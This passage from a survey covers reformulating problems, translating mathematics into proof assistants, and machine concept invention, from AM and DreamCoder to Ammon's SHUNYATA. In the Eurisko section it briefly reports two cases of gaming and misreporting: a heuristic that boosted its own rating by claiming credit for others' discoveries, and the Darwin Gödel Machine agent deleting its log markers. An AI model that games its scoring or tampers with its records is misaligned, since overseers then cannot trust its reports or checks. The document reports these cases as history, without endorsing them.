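The same conditions are easy to refute when written as equations. Each of the 108 possible domino positions gets a number, 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. For each square, the numbers for the positions that cover it add up to 1. Every position covers exactly one square of each color, so adding the equations for the 32 squares of one color gives 32 dominoes, while adding the other 30 equations gives 30. Once someone has thought of using equations, a program can find this contradiction without being told about colors, by adding and subtracting multiples of the equations until all the unknowns cancel. Each position appears in the equations of two neighboring squares, so it cancels only if those two equations have opposite signs, and the resulting pattern of signs is the coloring.

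Heule and colleagues kept the true-or-false variables but changed the rules. Their proof system lets a program add a condition that doesn't follow from the others, as long as it can show that the condition won't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical ones, so the program can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. With this condition and a similar one, producing a proof for a 50 × 50 board took about a second. Heule and colleagues found the argument by studying proofs from a modified solver, which had used the trick in particular places, and recognizing that it worked in general.

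### Missionaries and cannibals

Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), studied how much a change of formulation can help. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Wherever there are missionaries, the cannibals must not outnumber them. Amarel reformulated the problem five times, and the main improvements were these:

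- He proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too. A program can therefore ignore the condition on the boat and treat each crossing as one action, without separate steps for boarding and landing.
- He replaced named people by counts. A state is now three numbers: the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank, and the side the boat is on.
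- He noticed that a solution run backward is also a solution with the banks exchanged. A program only has to search half the way and can get the other half by reflection.
- He drew the states as a grid, where the safe ones form a Z, and found a few critical points on it. With ready-made routines for moving between these points, a program needs almost no search, however many people have to cross.

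Replacing names with counts already greatly reduces the number of states. If each person can be on either bank, three of each kind give 128 states, and counting reduces these to 32. With nine of each kind, counting reduces 524,288 states to 200.

Amarel made all these changes himself. He thought that programs of his time could prove the boat condition redundant and replace individual people with counts, and that a search for symmetries was "within sight". He left open whether the grid, which helps people a great deal, would help a machine. He also argued that the problem solver should be responsible for finding the best formulation.

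### A geometry inside a disc

Amarel's reformulations apply to one kind of puzzle. An interpretation, in the logicians' sense, moves a whole theory. The classic example concerns hyperbolic geometry, which keeps Euclid's other axioms but has more than one line through a given point that never meets a given line. In the 19th century, Eugenio Beltrami and Felix Klein showed how to translate it into Euclidean geometry. Draw a circle and translate as follows:

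- "Point" becomes "point inside the circle".
- "Line" becomes "chord of the circle, without its endpoints".
- "For every point" becomes "for every point inside the circle", and likewise for lines.
- To compare lengths, extend the segment from P to Q until it meets the circle at A and B, in the order A, P, Q, B. Two segments have the same length if the ratio (AQ · PB) / (AP · QB) is the same for both. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches the circle, so by this measure the disc is infinitely large.

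The hyperbolic axiom about parallels holds under this translation. Through a point not on a given chord, one can draw many chords that do not meet the given one, because the extended lines meet only outside the circle, where there are no "points".

To establish the interpretation, someone has to prove the translation of each hyperbolic axiom in Euclidean geometry. The rules of logic are the same in both theories, so a program can then translate any hyperbolic proof line by line. Every theorem of hyperbolic geometry becomes a Euclidean theorem about chords, so hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is. In that case nobody can prove Euclid's axiom of parallels from his other axioms, since the same proof would work in hyperbolic geometry and contradict the hyperbolic axiom. Hilbert accepted this impossibility result as a solution to the ancient problem.

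Beltrami and Klein chose the target, but a machine could also search for an interpretation. If the first theory has finitely many axioms, a program can go through all possible translations and all proofs in the second theory until it has proved every translated axiom. The program will eventually find an interpretation if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever, like the search for MU. Even a successful search would usually take far too long.

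### One host language for many logics

The two geometries share their rules of inference. To handle systems with different rules, logicians developed *logical frameworks*, formal systems in which one can define other formal systems. Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin introduced a well-known one, LF, in 1987. To define a logic in LF, one declares a type of statements and, for each statement A, a type Proof(A) whose members are the proofs of A. Each rule of inference is a function. The basic rule for "and" takes a member of Proof(A) and a member of Proof(B) and returns a member of Proof(A and B). LF checks a proof by checking that the types match. Adding one function that returns a member of Proof(A or not-A) for any A turns intuitionistic logic into classical logic.

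Lawrence Paulson's proof assistant Isabelle also has a small host logic, in which people have defined first-order logic, set theory and higher-order logic. Dedukti extends LF with rewrite rules, so it can treat 2 + 2 and 4 as the same expression without a separate proof step. In 2018 François Thiré used Dedukti to export a library of arithmetic, including Fermat's little theorem, to the proof assistants Coq and Matita and to provers based on higher-order logic. The library used only a simple logic that all these systems can express.

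A framework lets a machine change its rules of inference without a new interpreter. The machine writes the declarations for the new logic as data, and the same program checks proofs in it. But the framework doesn't check that the rules are sound. For example, the unsound rule that infers A from "A or B" has a valid type in LF. A framework also doesn't relate the logics it hosts, so someone still has to define a function from proofs in one logic to proofs in the other. Some logics are also hard to encode directly. LF allows a proof to use an assumption many times or not at all, so a logic in which proofs must use each assumption exactly once needs a more roundabout encoding.

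### Translations that preserve truth

Logical frameworks describe a logic by its proofs. In the 1980s Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall instead described a logic by which sentences are true in which structures. Their definition of a logic, which they called an *institution*, has four parts: vocabularies, the sentences of each vocabulary, the structures (*models*) that give each vocabulary a meaning, and a relation M ⊨ *e*, meaning that the sentence *e* is true in the model M. They required only that changing the vocabulary never change what is true.

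A translation from one institution to another carries sentences forward and models backward. Let α translate the sentences, and let β turn each model of the target into a model of the source. The requirement is:

M ⊨ α(*e*) exactly if β(M) ⊨ *e*.

In the geometric example, α replaces "line" with "chord", and β maps a Euclidean plane to the disc inside it. The resulting statement about chords is true in the plane exactly when the original statement about lines is true in the disc.

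Consequences therefore carry over. Suppose *e* follows from some axioms, and M is a model of the translated axioms. Then β(M) is a model of the original axioms, so *e* is true in β(M) and α(*e*) is true in M. The converse also holds if β reaches every model of the source. In that case a person or a program can translate a question into a logic that has a good automatic prover, get an answer, and trust it for the original question. The Heterogeneous Tool Set, by Till Mossakowski, Christian Maeder and Klaus Lüttich, does this using a network of logics and translations. Its developers supply the network, and its users choose which logic to move a problem to.

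### Turning formulas into diagrams

People also solve problems by drawing pictures, which frameworks and institutions were not designed to handle. Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Systems Theory*, describe formulas, sketches and metro maps in one format. For each system, they record how its expressions are built from parts, which expressions follow from which, and other properties, such as the number of stops on a metro line.

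In *Structure Transfer*, Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) explain how to carry out a change of representation. Suppose the starting formula is "A ⊆ B and B ∩ C = ∅", meaning that A lies inside B, and B and C don't overlap. The goal is a diagram of closed curves that depicts it. The method uses *transfer schemas*, rules that connect two systems:

1. A diagram depicts "X and Y" if it depicts X and also depicts Y. This splits the goal in two.
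2. To depict A ⊆ B, add the curve for B so that the region for A lies inside it.
3. To depict B ∩ C = ∅, add the curve for C so that the region for B lies outside it.

The method works backward from the goal, and at each step adds just enough to the unfinished diagram for the next schema to apply. When no goals remain, the steps form a proof that the diagram depicts the formula. The diagram also shows that A and C don't overlap, which isn't stated in the formula.

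*Oruga* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's program for this. The program turned the equation 1 + 2 + 3 = 3(3 + 1)/2 into a triangle of six dots that one can build in two ways, one for each side of the equation. The general version of the picture proves Gauss's formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers, but the program handled only *n* = 3.

The user names the target system in advance, and people write the schemas. It is often undecidable whether two expressions mean the same thing, so no method can always complete the transfer. The theory therefore also allows partial results. Raggi and colleagues leave open how a program should choose which schema to try next.

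To choose a target formalism, Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues score the available systems in *How to (Re)represent it?* on this problem: 4% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 95% of those who have it and negative for 90% of those who don't. The task is to find the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. It can be solved with Bayes's formula, a table, or rectangles whose areas stand for probabilities. Each method gives 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.096), or about 28%.

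For the score, an expert lists the problem's features, such as its symbols and the laws it needs, and rates the importance of each from 0 to 1. Correspondences, each with a strength from 0 to 1, link these features to another system. For example, events correspond to regions, and adding probabilities corresponds to adding areas. A system's score is the sum of importance times strength over its correspondences, leaving out redundant ones. Bayesian notation scored 17.4, areas 11.4, the table 8.4 and ordinary language 6.9. Eleven people who work with mathematics agreed on the best and the worst, but rated areas and the table about equally.

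A second measure estimates the effort a reader needs, based on nine properties such as the variety of symbols and the number of steps in the solution. By this measure, Bayesian notation was best for experts and areas were best for novices, which matched the eleven people's first choices. This is weak evidence, because the test covered one problem and the researchers set the parameters themselves. A more basic flaw is that the measure requires a known solution, so a machine choosing its own formalism can't use it on an unsolved problem.

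### From textbook to Lean

Language models can translate without hand-written schemas. Researchers call the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language *autoformalization*. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had translated the problems by hand, as *ProofBridge* (2025) points out. A translation mistake is dangerous because the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The same risk applies to the large AI proofs of 2026.

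Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They recorded how often Lean could process the result (it "compiles") and how often language models acting as judges also accepted it as faithful to the original:

| Translator | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
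| GPT-5.2, with another model's drafts, search and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The true accuracy of the two newer models may be higher than 83%. Claude Opus 5.5 and another model reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations more closely, classified only 4 as wrong, and attributed the rest to errors by the judge or defective textbook statements. But nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

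GPT-5.2's errors show how a translated statement can compile and still be wrong. One theorem concerns a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns them the inverse 0 for convenience. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity matrix that the conclusion requires, so the translated theorem is false. In another case, the translation of a condition on loops never used the loop, so the condition always held. Other systems produced statements that were trivially true or had contradictory assumptions.

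With Lean's error messages as its only tool, GPT-5.2 produced 127 accepted translations, up from 45. It also produced 76 translations that compiled but failed the test of meaning, up from 9. A model that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear may change its meaning.

*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) found that rewording a theorem without changing its meaning could also change the result, mostly because the model then wrote invalid code. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. That difference makes sense, since a kernel catches errors in proofs but doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original theorem. For the benchmark *MathAdv* (2026), a second language model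 and two human experts therefore checked each statement after it compiled.

### From one proof assistant to another

When the original is already formal, a machine can sometimes prove that its translation is faithful. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated statements into Lean from a textbook written for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. For each Rocq statement, a program generated a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, and the models had to prove it too. They succeeded for 97% of 1,276 statements. Gross (2026) reports in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* that the translations take up about 60,000 lines of Lean, and the proofs that they match the originals take up about 720,000 lines of Rocq. No such correctness theorem is available when the original is in English.

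Models did about as well on contest problems without this safeguard. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues translated 478 of 488 formal statements into Rocq, and experts who checked 150 of the translations found three errors.

Proofs are much harder to move than statements. GPT-5.5 had the best result of any model tested on the benchmark *ITPEval* (2026), but it translated only 36 of 696 proofs (5.2%) of theorems from real libraries on the first attempt. The benchmark covers Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, which have different logics and libraries. A typical proof script cites lemmas by name and calls automatic procedures, and the target system may have no equivalent for either. In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau therefore gave a model the *proof term*, the low-level record that a proof assistant makes of a finished proof, and had it write a new script for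 the other system.

With more time and repeated feedback, models can move much larger bodies of proof. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a team of coding agents ported CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents could rework a proof where the libraries and definitions differed, whereas older translation programs relied on a close match between the two logics.

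In all these projects, people chose the target formalism, often for practical reasons. For example, they ported Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean partly to use Mathlib. A model could instead try a problem in several proof assistants and keep the first proof that a kernel accepts, but this would help only if one of the existing formalisms suited the problem.

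## Can a machine invent concepts and tell which are worth keeping?

When no available formalism suits a problem, someone may have to define a new concept, like the colors of the squares in the chessboard problem. Such a definition can make a proof feasible to find, even though it adds no theorems about dominoes and, as Fodor rightly argued, nothing a learner couldn't already express.

### How a definition shortens a search

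Suppose a program chooses among 10 moves at each step, and the proof it needs has 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ sequences of that length. Suppose also that the proof is one four-step pattern repeated five times. With a definition of the pattern and a lemma about it, the program can do each repetition in one step. The proof then has 5 steps with 11 possible moves at each, which leaves 161,051 sequences to search. But if the program also keeps 999 useless lemmas, it has 1,010 moves at each step and about 10¹⁵ sequences to search. A program that invents concepts therefore also has to choose which ones to keep.

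Lemmas can save far more than this. Gentzen showed that any proof in standard logic can be rewritten without lemmas (Aryal, 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*). Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed that the rewritten proof can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). In 1984, George Boolos gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would be too long to write down in the physical universe without them.

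Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, compare definitions to decimal notation. If the only number symbol is 1, writing 999,999 as a sum takes 999,999 ones. With names for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, it takes 54 terms. They found a similar pattern in Mathlib. A typical entry is about 50 to 120 tokens long, however many layers of earlier entries it rests on. If one replaces every reference with what it stands for, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. Faster hardware wouldn't remove the need for definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that even agents a billion times faster than people couldn't handle proofs that long.

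### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat described his program AM (Automated Mathematician) in his 1976 Stanford dissertation. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them, and many rules of thumb called *heuristics*. One heuristic was to generalize a condition that almost nothing satisfies, and another was to look at extreme cases.

AM reached the whole numbers by generalizing equality of lists. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the remaining lists are equal. AM dropped the requirement that the first items be equal, which left a relation that holds exactly when two lists have the same length. It then replaced every item in a list by the same mark, so that each list stood for a number. It went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. It found the primes by looking at numbers with very few divisors, and conjectured from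 examples that every number has a unique factorization into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

After that, AM produced little of interest. Lenat said this was because he had written its heuristics for sets and lists, and they worked poorly for numbers. AM could create new concepts but not new heuristics.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could modify them and rate their worth. One new heuristic quickly rose almost to the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including safeguards, so Lenat finally added a small part that they couldn't change. Four decades later, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent exploited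 the same weakness when it deleted its log markers.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published account of AM didn't match the program, that it was too vague in places for anyone to rebuild AM from it, and that some of the rules behind the most impressive steps looked as though Lenat had written them for those steps. The rule that turned lists into numbers was one of their examples.

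The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and that a small change to a short Lisp program about lists often yields another meaningful piece of mathematics. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, conclude that much of AM's apparent creativity came from this encoding. That is a fair criticism of AM as a general method. It also suggests that much of a machine's ability to invent concepts can come from a good starting language, which a designer may be able to choose.

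### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, looks for concepts in programs it has already written. It receives tasks, each with example inputs and outputs, and repeats three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. Then it looks for patterns in those programs that are worth adding to its library, and rewrites the programs to use them. Finally, it trains a neural network to guide the next search, using both the solved tasks and programs it generates, or "dreams", from the library.

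Suppose it has found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number:

```
double(l)   = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) + first(l), double(rest(l)))
subtract(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) - 1, subtract(rest(l)))
```

Here `cons` puts an item at the front of a list. The programs differ in the middle, where one has `first(l) + first(l)` and the other has `first(l) - 1`. DreamCoder can rewrite the first expression as "apply the function *z* → *z* + *z* to `first(l)`", and the second as "apply *z* → *z* − 1 to `first(l)`". Everything outside the two small functions now matches, so DreamCoder can turn it into a library entry with a blank for the function:

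```
map(f, l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(f(first(l)), map(f, rest(l)))
```

The original programs become `map(z → z + z, l)` and `map(z → z - 1, l)`. To square every number in a list, DreamCoder now only has to find *z* → *z* · *z*.

DreamCoder keeps an entry in its library if the library and the programs rewritten to use it are together shorter than before, allowing for how well the programs still fit the tasks. Entries can build on one another. In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element and then the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest elements in turn. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same sorting program by brute force from the original operations would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

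People supplied DreamCoder's tasks and the examples that determine whether a program solves them. DreamCoder also measures a concept's value only on tasks it has already solved, although the concept is meant to help with others.

### A theorem library grown from three axioms

The agent that Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built doesn't need tasks from people. It works in a *Hilbert system* for propositional logic, the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or". This system has three axioms and one rule, *modus ponens*, which leads from X and "if X then Y" to Y. The agent builds its library as follows:

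1. It keeps a stack of formulas. In each move, it adds one of the axioms or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. A neural network chooses the moves, given a goal formula.
2. Whenever the stack contains a single formula, the agent has proved that formula, even if it was aiming for another. The new theorem becomes a possible goal for later, and the moves that led to it become training data.
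3. After 25 rounds of training, the agent selects theorems for its library. It drops special cases of other theorems and favors those that the network has trouble proving again. If the network has tried a theorem *n* times and succeeded *m* times, its score is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and low scores go first. One success in eight attempts gives 0.2, while eight in eight gives 0.9.
4. Each selected theorem becomes a new move, and a new network starts training with the larger set of moves.

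After six generations, the library had 38 theorems. The agent had discovered tens of thousands in all, including 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems that it had not seen in training. GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 23% of the set at its highest setting. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, while the agent had made more than a million attempts at proving various goals.

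The library also helped other reasoners, which is better evidence of its value. GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5 proved more of the problems when they could use the 38 theorems as lemmas. For example, GPT-5 could then prove A → (¬A → B). One of the two lemmas it used, ¬A → (A → B), is obviously related to the goal. The other was (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))), which few people would think to write down.

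Ota and colleagues tested only this one axiom system. It is an easy setting in one respect, because a truth table settles whether any formula is valid and only finding a proof is difficult. The agent's library of lemmas shortens proofs but adds no new symbols to the language. The result therefore shows that a machine can choose useful lemmas, which is easier than inventing useful concepts.

### Learning what is interesting

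People wrote the rules that these systems use to choose which concepts to keep. Lenat wrote 243 heuristics for AM. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns a rule for this instead. Its environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making new definitions from old ones. One of them takes a relation such as *y* = *x* × *z* and defines a new relation that holds when some *z* satisfies the old one, which gives "*x* divides *y*".

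In FERMAT, a measure of interestingness is a short Python program that scores concepts, and the scores influence which ones the system develops further. GPT-4o-mini writes new measures by varying the best ones so far. In a version called EvoAbstract, it also collects useful subroutines from them, much as DreamCoder builds its library. For number theory, a measure is judged by how many of 180 textbook concepts, conjectures and theorems the system finds in 60 seconds.

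When the search started from basic arithmetic, random choices produced an average of 4.4 textbook items. The best measure written by people produced 8.6, and the best measures from EvoAbstract produced 24.0. The same method reached 22.4 without collecting subroutines, so collecting them contributed little. When the search started from only zero, the successor function and equality, the learned measures had a much smaller advantage, producing about 10 items compared with 8.2 for the best measure written by people.

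The system found addition, multiplication and divisibility from the smaller starting set, and primes from the larger one. Like AM, it then had trouble going further. It had so many other concepts by the time it defined primes that it rarely did anything useful with them.

The textbook acts as an answer key, so a concept that isn't in it gets no credit, however useful it might be. As a result, the measures come to favor concepts people already know are worth keeping.

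### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang name the two difficulties. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and making them stable enough to reuse. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when none of the system's present standards can measure its value. Cao and Yang distinguish the verifier gap from mere delay. A drug trial may take years, but its criteria for success are known in advance, whereas a new concept may prove useful for questions that nobody can state without it.

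They also give two conditions for a new concept π to be useful. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that the system can find within its search budget, and *L*′(*f*) the corresponding length once π is available. Let *L*(π) be the length of π's definition.

- The concept repays its cost across a family of tasks: *L*(π) + Σ *L*′(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*).
- At least one task that the system could not solve within its budget becomes solvable.

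For example, suppose the system can find any solution of up to 20 symbols. Four tasks have solutions of 18, 18, 19 and 20 symbols, and a fifth needs 26, which is too long. All five solutions contain the same passage of 8 symbols. A new concept that takes 12 symbols to define replaces this passage with a single symbol, saving 7 symbols per solution. The first four solutions shrink to 11, 11, 12 and 13 symbols. With the definition, that makes 59 symbols instead of 75, so the concept saves more symbols than its definition adds. The fifth solution shrinks to 19 symbols, so the system can now find it. If only one task had used the concept, the definition would have added 12 symbols and saved only 7.

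The example has to apply the first condition only to the four tasks that were already solvable. Cao and Yang set *L*(*f*) to infinity for an unsolvable task, so one such task makes the right-hand side infinite. Taken literally, the inequality then holds for any concept that makes all the tasks solvable, however wasteful, and fails for any concept that leaves one unsolved.

A more serious problem is that someone has to choose the family of tasks. DreamCoder comes close to meeting both conditions, but only for the tasks people gave it. Cao and Yang therefore say it has partial control over its vocabulary and none over its standards. They say no current system clearly has both kinds of control, and that no current system without mathematical training would invent the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. AM did arrive at numbers without starting from them,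 but it started from lists in a language that made the step unusually easy.

### How well can anyone judge a concept in advance?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on the verifier gap. Gangloff examined which theorems in Mathlib people single out by listing them as main results, including them in collections such as "100 theorems", or naming them. He then trained a simple statistical model on features available once a theorem has a proof, such as the lengths of the statement, the proof, and the chain of earlier results the proof rests on.

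The model compared pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one that people had singled out and one that they hadn't, and ranked the singled-out theorem higher in 78% to 83% of cases. Information about how often later proofs used the theorem didn't improve its accuracy. A machine can therefore make much of the judgment immediately for theorems, which counts against a broad reading of Cao and Yang's claim.

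For definitions, by contrast, the model used the same kinds of features but picked out the main ones in only 61% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A language model acting as judge managed 55%. Later use was a better guide, at 68%. Gangloff also looked at 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024. Once he accounted for how much other entries used them at that time, their form did not help predict how much other entries would use them later.

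This supports Cao and Yang, with some reservations. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, so its score is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The features mostly measure size, novelty and connections, and don't capture what a definition is for. Most of Mathlib's definitions also express concepts that mathematicians had used for decades. Mathematicians had dropped most of the bad ideas before anyone wrote them in Lean, which makes the remaining ones harder to tell apart.

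Aryal's measurements of AI-written proofs offer weaker support. He asked how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it, and what share of that saving the author had achieved. In a sample of 96 OpenAI projects the share was 31%, compared with 73% in Mathlib. When he excluded proofs that call automatic procedures, the shares were 55% and 86%. In 40% of the OpenAI proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer overall, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in two research projects by people. Reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs, so the research projects are a fairer comparison. A claim that lengthens the finished proof may still have helped the model find that proof. Intermediate claims inside a single proof are also less ambitious than new concepts.

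The strongest objection to Cao and Yang is that mathematicians may not be able to judge concepts in advance either. People wrote the definitions in Gangloff's study, and people also often learn which definitions matter by using them. Cao and Yang acknowledge that science partly solves this problem because many researchers follow their own curiosity, which keeps some ideas alive until others find a use for them. A population of machines could do the same.

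An early benefit is enough reason to keep a concept, even if no one foresees its later benefits. Gauss's sign for congruence shortened arguments in the book that introduced it, and DreamCoder's `map` helps as soon as several programs share its pattern. The verifier gap is therefore most serious for concepts with no early benefit, and for new constructions in the AI proofs of 2026 that have so far been used for only one theorem. Gangloff suggests that a machine keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. It could store those not yet shown to be useful outside its main search, where they wouldn't add to the number of moves.

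A machine would still have to decide which concepts to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied whether past progress can guide this choice. In their model, a machine looks for ever shorter descriptions of data as it uses more computing time. They proved that the chance of finding a still shorter description falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement, and experiments with three simple universal systems supported this result. This suggests working on ideas that have recently led to progress. But the data in their model stay the same, while the problems that would justify a new concept may not exist yet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that language models trained on human writing can guide the choice instead, because what people find worth learning may not be what helps a machine.

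Judging concepts by their use also requires a steady supply of problems. People provided the tasks for DreamCoder and the textbook list for FERMAT. Ota and colleagues' agent found its own goals, but they were all theorems of the logic it started with.

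## What designs have been proposed for a reasoner that keeps building new systems?

A machine that needs new problems can find them in questions its own formal system cannot settle. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has such questions, and a reasoner could build its next system to answer them. Kurt Ammon, a computer scientist at the University of Hamburg, began working on a design of this kind in the 1980s.

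### Ammon's creative machines

In *Beyond Turing Machines*, Ammon (2009) applies the diagonal construction to computable functions that give an answer for every whole number. If a program lists such functions as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, then *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1 is another such function that isn't on the list.

Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, has the machine add *g* to the front of the list and repeat the step. His starting list contains the constant functions, *f*ᵢ(*n*) = *i*. The first new function is then *n* + 1, the second has the values 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, …, and the third has the values 4, 4, 2, 3, 4, …. The construction guarantees that each new function was missing from the list, but not that it is useful. The second, for example, just returns its input, except at *n* = 1.

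Ammon calls a machine *creative* if it can go beyond any given Turing machine in this way. He proves that no Turing machine generates all the functions that a machine C can generate with this construction, because C could take a description of that Turing machine and build a function that the Turing machine does not generate.

An ordinary computer can carry out the construction too, so the theorem can't distinguish creative machines from ordinary ones. The theorem compares a machine that receives input with machines that receive none. A program that only prints back what people type has the property Ammon proves for C, because with the right inputs it could print any of these functions, and no program without input lists them all. Ammon says that a creative machine's present state and input completely determine its next instruction. In 2009 he also wrote that his work does not refute the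 thesis of Alonzo Church and Turing that a Turing machine can compute whatever a definite procedure can.

*An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (Ammon, 2013) describes a procedure Q that fills in a table. When someone asks for the entry in an empty row, Q enters a fixed default value. When someone gives Q a program that lists functions, Q applies the diagonal construction to it and stores the result in the first empty row. Ammon argues that no program computes this table, because if one did, somebody could give it to Q, and Q would store a result that the program doesn't produce. He concludes that Church's thesis fails for procedures like Q, as long as existing programs always become part of their input, a requirement he calls the *existence principle*.

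This argument covers only programs that somebody gives to Q. If nobody gives it any, Q enters the default value in every row, and a one-line program computes the same table. Giving Q that program would change the later rows, but in that case nobody has done so. In *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes*, Ammon (2016) specifies that a program "exists" when it exists physically, for instance where a camera could see it. His proof then shows that no program physically available to the machine matches its output, which is weaker than his conclusion that there is no such program at all. Ammon also concedes in 2013 that if a single program supplies all of Q's inputs, Q's output is computably enumerable. He objects, correctly, that this restriction makes Q less general, but his concession means that any uncomputability has to come from whoever supplies the inputs.

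In 2016 Ammon also applied his principle to Gödel's theorem. For a formal system S, he constructs an *observing system*, a copy of S with an extra symbol that refers to S. The observing system proves "if S is consistent, then G", where G represents S's Gödel sentence, and Ammon regards it as more powerful than S. But he also shows that S proves the corresponding implication. To prove G without the condition, the observing system needs the consistency of S as an axiom, which the extra symbol doesn't provide.

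### What SHUNYATA produced

Ammon's design has two main parts. The *reflection base* contains a universal programming language, a few elementary concepts, and knowledge about both, such as the kind of input each function takes and the kind of result it gives. *Analytical spaces* contain partial knowledge about limited subjects. The machine creates new spaces from the reflection base and earlier spaces, and sometimes merges them.

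For example, suppose the reflection base records that first(L) is a member of the list L and that *x* < *y* is a statement about two members. The machine can combine these to form "*x* < first(L)", which splits a list into the items below its first item and the rest. This is the main idea of Quicksort, a standard sorting program. Ammon hypothesizes that a machine could build up all its knowledge in such steps and later revise any of it except the programming language.

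His program SHUNYATA tried out parts of this design. Ammon's *An Architecture for Mathematical Cognition* describes how it analyzes proofs and extracts concepts and strategies for harder proofs in other theories. *The Automatic Acquisition of Proof Methods* (Ammon 1988) reports that it started from elementary functions, such as the union of sets, and built increasingly powerful proof methods, each based on the one before. According to Ammon, these methods found a simpler proof of SAM's Lemma than any previously known, and the lemma was about as hard as the best provers of the time could handle. This is the project's most impressive result, because the program wrote the methods itself. But a new way to find proofs doesn't change which proofs are valid, so SHUNYATA didn't extend its formal system in this experiment.

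SHUNYATA's best-known result is a proof of Gödel's first theorem, which Ammon describes in *An automatic proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (1993). One of the program's heuristics constructed several formulas from elementary parts, and SHUNYATA proved that one of them was undecidable. Since mathematicians usually construct such a formula with the diagonal method, Ammon wrote that the program had implicitly rediscovered that method. SHUNYATA also proved theorems of analysis, including the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous.

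*Letter to the Editor* (Brüning, Thielscher and Bibel, 1993) rejected the claim of rediscovery. Ammon had given SHUNYATA three definitions and five lemmas about provability, consistency and the numbering of formulas. The rules for building the formula also required it to contain a particular predicate that relates the number of a formula to the numbers of its proofs. SHUNYATA only had to negate this predicate and add the right quantifiers, and it still failed three times before succeeding. Brüning and colleagues concluded that the intellectual achievement lay in the definitions and lemmas.

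They also gave the same information to SETHEO, a general theorem prover, which found the same proof in under 15 minutes. Because they had supplied the undecidable formula instead of letting SETHEO guess it, they multiplied its time by four to allow for SHUNYATA's failed attempts, which gives about an hour, compared with nine hours for SHUNYATA. The adjustment is rough, but the comparison suggests that the proof didn't depend on SHUNYATA's special architecture.

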